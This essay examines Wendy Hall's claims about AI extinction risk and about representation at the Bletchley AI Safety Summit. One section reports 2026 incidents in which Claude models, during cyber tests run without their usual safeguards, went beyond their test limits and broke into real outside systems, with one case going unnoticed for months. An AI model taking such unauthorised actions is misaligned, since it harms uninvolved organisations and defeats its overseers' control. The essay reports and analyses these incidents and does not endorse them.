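In 2023 Hall had ruled out human extinction from AI for a lifetime. By January 2025 she was making a narrower claim. She said at the Royal Society that, "scientifically", generative AI would never threaten humanity's existence by "going rogue", but that AI might do so in future "as the technology evolves". She did not say when, and the printed talk contains no scientific argument for "never".

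Hall spent more time on why people were afraid. She thought technology companies had "over hyped" the threat and the media had spread it in a frightening way. She also criticised Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and Nobel laureate, for how he explained leaving Google in 2023. As she remembered it, he said roughly that he was leaving because "it is all too dangerous". She felt this "was not the right thing to say", and thought he had since become "a bit wiser about things".

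Hall's explanation does not fit Hinton well. She supposed that he had wanted to speak without the constraints of working for a big technology company. Someone who leaves such a company to speak freely may be wrong about the danger, but is probably not trying to promote its products. Her suspicion is more plausible for Elon Musk. She told the Lords that Musk had called for a six-month pause in AI development because he was starting his own AI company.

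Hall applied the same suspicion to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in her evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). She told MPs that Anthropic had called its new model, Mythos, too dangerous to release the week before. The companies "cry wolf all the time", she said, recalling that OpenAI had said the same of a GPT model in February 2019. She accepted that Anthropic was partly being careful, but she also saw "a huge element of hype", meant to persuade customers that they would have to buy the product to keep up.

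She said Silicon Valley's companies "seem to want it both ways", selling their products while warning of an existential threat. That October, Mittelstadt and his colleague Sandra Wachter made a related complaint in *AI's existential crisis* (2026), arguing that a public which funds companies issuing such warnings should demand more than promises of economic growth.

Hall concluded that "we have time" to learn how to measure what AI systems do, because the technology "is not moving as quickly as they tell us".

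### What happened in 2026

The warning about Mythos looks better founded now than it did to Hall in April. On 4 August the AI Security Institute published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, a model in that line. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

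In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had put them online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions, which is standard in such tests.

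Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January but which the company did not discover until August. So when Hall told MPs in April that there was time, a model had already broken into a real system and its developer had not noticed. After that discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

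The desire to attract customers by exaggerating a model's abilities explains these disclosures poorly, because a state body reported the Mythos 5 incident first and Anthropic was admitting its own failures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning", and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

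If "going rogue" means taking harmful actions that nobody authorised, then Claude, a generative AI, did so less than two years after Hall said this would never happen. But she was speaking of a threat to human existence, and these cases fall far short of that. People had given the models hacking tasks and removed some of their safeguards, and the models continued when they should have stopped. None of this shows that a model wanted to harm humanity, could have done so, or could have resisted being switched off. The nine runs out of 43 also give no basis for estimating the probability of extinction.

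The incidents are evidence about whether skilled developers and testers can keep a capable system within the limits they set, which is one part of the case for existential risk. In these tests they sometimes could not, even though containing the model was part of their job. That makes Hall's flat denial to Lipsey harder to defend, but it does not provide a numerical estimate of the risk.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will surpass human experts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its estimates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The researcher Ege Erdil gave later estimates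 in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026): a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and very capable AI need not be deadly. They matter more for Hall's claim that there is time to develop measurements. She would have about 14 years on Erdil's median, but might have only one or two on the AI Futures Project's view. She has not said how long the work would take.

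Some frontier risks have become present harms. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that a cyberattack the week before on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits and pensions, had been "enabled using AI tools", according to Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). In Calder's terms, cyberattacks are an old risk that AI can amplify. By Hall's test of immediate harm, such attacks now belong near the top of her list, beside face recognition.

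## Who was invited and who was left out

Hall thought ministers had the wrong priorities partly because they were listening to too few people. Before the summit she told the Royal Academy of Engineering that technology companies were "currently leading the debate". She did not mind the government consulting them, but she said that their main interest was making money and that the debate needed "many more voices".

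Since then she has made five separate complaints about attendance at Bletchley, three of them with co-authors:

- Poorer countries, November 2023. Hall and Ray welcomed the presence of governments such as those of Brazil, Kenya and Rwanda. Outside governments, they called representation of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, "middling at best".
- Large technology companies, November 2023. The same article described these companies as present "in full force", and added that they often funded the research institutions on the list.
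- Civil society, December 2023. Critics had said that the summit included few organisations that champion human rights, safety and security. Hawes and Hall found this "more difficult to disagree with" than complaints about the agenda. They also wanted a place for groups that work for poorer and marginalised people, and for more social scientists.
- Academics, October 2024. Hall said in a speech in Oxford that the government had invited very few academics compared with business executives, as UKTN reported.
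- Women, October 2024. She said the same about women in that speech.

Hall and Ray gave practical reasons why few participants came from poorer countries. They called the process before the summit "opaque" and said that participants from outside government were told they had a place a month or less beforehand. British visas took three weeks on average, which left little time to spare, and many organisations struggle to pay for travel. These obstacles would explain why some people who were invited could not come, but not why the organisers failed to invite others.

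### What the official list shows

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 from industry, 27 visiting governments and 7 multilateral organisations, such as UNESCO. Academic and civil society bodies were the largest group, so Hall's October 2024 remark that "It was all government policy wonks and people from industry" is not literally true. A year earlier, she and Ray had complained that European and American research institutions crowded the list, which is hard to reconcile with a summit that had no academics. She was probably exaggerating for a live audience, since she mentioned small numbers of academics in the same speech.

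Her milder claim about academics is better supported. Seventeen of the 46 bodies are universities or parts of universities, but the only British universities among them are Birmingham, Liverpool John Moores and Oxford, which appears three times. If each of the 17 had sent one person, they would have made up about one in nine of the 150 or so people present. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, attended the first day. Margetts (2023), in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, described herself as "one of the very few academics" there, but found the range of organisations "truly impressive".

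The civil society groups on the list include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which work on harms from AI already in use, and groups concerned mainly with extreme risks, such as the Future of Life Institute. The list includes no trade unions or large human rights charities.

Hall and Ray may have been too generous about the summit's inclusion of the Global South. Of the 86 organisations from academia, civil society and industry, only seven were from low- and middle-income countries, and four of those were Chinese. The other three were an Argentine university, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and Rise Networks, a Nigerian company. India and Brazil were represented only by their governments.

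The complaint about American companies is also well founded, at least for the industry group. Half of its 40 members were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, and 18 of the 34 technology companies were large, established firms. The US government and about 20 American universities, think tanks and civil society groups were also on the list, making roughly a third of it American.

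These numbers count organisations, not people. Margetts worked for two of the listed bodies, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, so one person may account for more than one entry. The list also does not give anyone's gender. Several women attended, including Margetts, Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, but these names don't show what proportion of attendees were women, so Hall's claim about women at Bletchley remains unproved.

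The list also does not show who joined the smaller meetings on the second day, most of which were held in private. At least one critic of the companies took part: Amba Kak, the executive director of AI Now. She told government leaders and company executives that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*).

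### The organisers and the open letter

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan the summit, said beforehand that there would be about 100 places and "very tough decisions about invitations", because Bletchley Park was a small venue and the organisers wanted a focused meeting. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reports that Clifford planned to admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that this would "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller firms, saying the purpose was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

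A small meeting has advantages. Margetts sat in roundtables of 35 delegates and thought they produced some meaningful discussion. But the organisers did not keep to Clifford's rule about companies. They admitted the trade body techUK, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace and the chip designer ARM, none of which was building the most powerful models. They could have given one of those places, or one of Oxford's three, to a trade union without making the meeting any larger, so limited space does not justify their choices.

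On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners made a similar objection in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter's central charge, that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". The letter's examples included people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm and people whom lenders profile unfairly by identity or postcode. It called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", which fits the official list much better than Hall's later "all" does.

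The signatories included two of Hall's former colleagues on the AI Council, Neil Lawrence and its chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. AI Now and Mozilla also signed, and both were represented at Bletchley. Kate Bell of the TUC said at the time that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only people shaping AI. A year later, Hall used the same phrase about the companies.

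### Whether the guest list narrowed the agenda

Hall and Ray thought the limited attendance and the limited agenda made each other worse. They believed American technology companies had sent more of their executives into discussions of AI governance and helped to set the agenda for those discussions. Hawes and Hall considered it "reasonable to suspect" that the companies had strongly influenced the focus on long-term risks, because some had a record of playing down known risks and resisting regulation. Neither text shows that any company asked ministers to include or omit a particular subject.

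The guest list probably did not produce the agenda. Ministers published their objectives on 4 September, and according to Hall and Ray, most participants from outside government heard about their places in October. If companies shaped the objectives, they did so earlier, through their access to ministers, and inviting more charities in October would not have reversed that influence. The simplest explanation is that the government's decision to concentrate on frontier AI determined both the agenda and the guest list, because it made the developers of frontier models the obvious guests.

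There is better evidence that a wider range of voices can broaden an agenda. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute recalled that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said the government extended the scope to other risks, such as misinformation that might damage democracy, after receiving feedback over the summer. The agenda still omitted some subjects. Chatham House's *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) objected that "alarmist narratives" about weapons and catastrophe distracted from the everyday harms that technology can amplify for women.

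Hall and Ray accepted that rules need the companies' support, and Hall has not argued for keeping them out. The summit's agreement on testing depended on developers giving state bodies access to their models. But a government can require that access without letting the companies choose which risks it studies, and Hall's complaint is strongest when it is about who makes that choice.

### The "tech bro takeover"

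In her October 2024 speech, Hall presented the summit as part of a longer change in who ran UK AI policy. She said senior women had helped to run the AI Council, "but the tech bro takeover changed all that", and she feared a "monoculture". UKTN reported that nine of the council's 19 members were women, including the chair, whereas the chair, director and three research directors of the new AI Safety Institute were men. The science secretary and the science minister were also men.

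The figures are right, but the comparison is uneven. The council advised ministers on the whole of AI policy, while the Institute tests models, so the Institute did not take over the council's job. Women also led the responsible department throughout the change. Chloe Smith was technology secretary at the council's last meeting, and Michelle Donelan held the post during the summit. The UK government's membership list shows that the council also had members from industry, including people from DeepMind, BT, Mastercard and the AI company Faculty. The council had more women, and it brought these industry members together with academics and public servants. According to the minutes of its last meeting (AI Council, 2023), members stressed that whatever replaced the council should represent "a diversity of backgrounds and viewpoints".

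Appointments since 2024 have answered only part of Hall's criticism. In 2025 Jade Leung, the Institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). This put a woman in a very senior post, but she had previously led the governance team at OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute, so her appointment did not reduce the influence of people from the large AI companies. In August 2026 the Institute's new director was again a man, Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set it up (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

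The government has also brought in some of the people who protested in 2023. Its Responsible AI Advisory Panel first met on 2 March 2026. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data chairs it, and the 14 other members include Lawrence and Adam Cantwell-Corn, who helped to organise the open letter and now works for the TUC. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* describes its job as advising on responsible AI and challenging the government's approach to its own products. Six weeks after the first meeting, Hall told MPs she could see no independent advice. Her claim was too sweeping, but she wanted a new council to oversee the whole national strategy, which the panel does not do.

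### "If it's not diverse, it's not ethical"

Hall's complaints reflected a general principle she had stated before the summit. *An internet with a global standard and global protocols* (Lacroix, 2023) reported her lecture at City, University of London on 8 February 2023, in which she adapted computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones's remark that computing is too important to leave to men. Hall said AI was too important to leave to computer scientists alone: "If it's not diverse, it's not ethical." In Business Reporter's *Building an ethical technological future*, she included age, ethnicity, culture and disability in diversity, as well as gender, and said that AI needed lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and historians.

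Taken literally, the principle is false. A committee of men could rightly ban a recruitment tool that discriminates against women, and a mixed committee could wrongly approve it. Hall gave a more modest explanation in New Delhi in 2026, when she asked how anyone will "sort out the biases" unless a variety of people discuss a problem. Her claim about what people are likely to notice is plausible, because those who suffer from a fault have more reason to look for it.

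Hall told AFP that gender bias "creeps through everything" because developers do not think about it, and that AI learns from the data of "a biased world". AFP's report, published by CTV News as *Alpha male AI world shuts out women*, cites a 2024 UNESCO study which found that language models described women in domestic roles more often than men. Putting more women in charge would not change the text a model has already learned from, but it might make it more likely that someone tests for bias and has the authority to delay a release.

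The principle can also be about fairness, since people who will bear the consequences of a decision arguably deserve a part in making it, even if their involvement would not change it. This was the open letter's argument for giving affected communities an "equal seat at the table". It suits workers and poorer countries because they do not have to spot something the experts missed. Its weakness is that AI affects nearly everyone, so somebody has to choose who gets a seat. Governments can reply that they already speak for their citizens, but most of the world's governments were not at Bletchley, and some that were, such as China's, do not answer to voters.

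Sara Hooker, who spoke on the same panel as Hall in New Delhi, took Hall to mean that how prestige and power are distributed shows whether people are serious about safety. Hooker thought that was fair but called it "naive" to expect a model to include everyone's perspective, and wanted developers to report which languages their models cover and what they have not tested, according to Digital Watch's transcript.

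Hawes and Hall had taken a similarly practical view in 2023, writing that a shared idea of how inclusion could work would be "more powerful than appeals to the principle". Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* describes a small example that had already taken place in the week of the summit. The organisation arranged for 11 members of the public to follow the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit, and they produced seven recommendations.

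### New Delhi

Hall and Ray had hoped that later summits would be "far more inclusive", and suggested that a larger one might combine open discussions with closed government talks, as the UN's climate conferences do. By February 2026 the summit had become so large that Hall was due to appear on three panels at once. She told her audience that it was "too big", with "not enough actual real debate".

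Hall also criticised the lack of women, calling the situation "amazingly awful". She said half the population had been missing the day before, when national leaders and company heads spoke. "There were no women," she added, before recalling one female chief executive and a couple of women on the later panels. AFP described a photograph of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with leading technology figures, which showed 13 men and one woman, Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere.

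Hall had given a keynote on the main stage earlier that week, and she told AFP that the many young Indian women attending had inspired her. But she objected that men still held nearly all the most prominent places, even at a summit with room for far more people than Bletchley.
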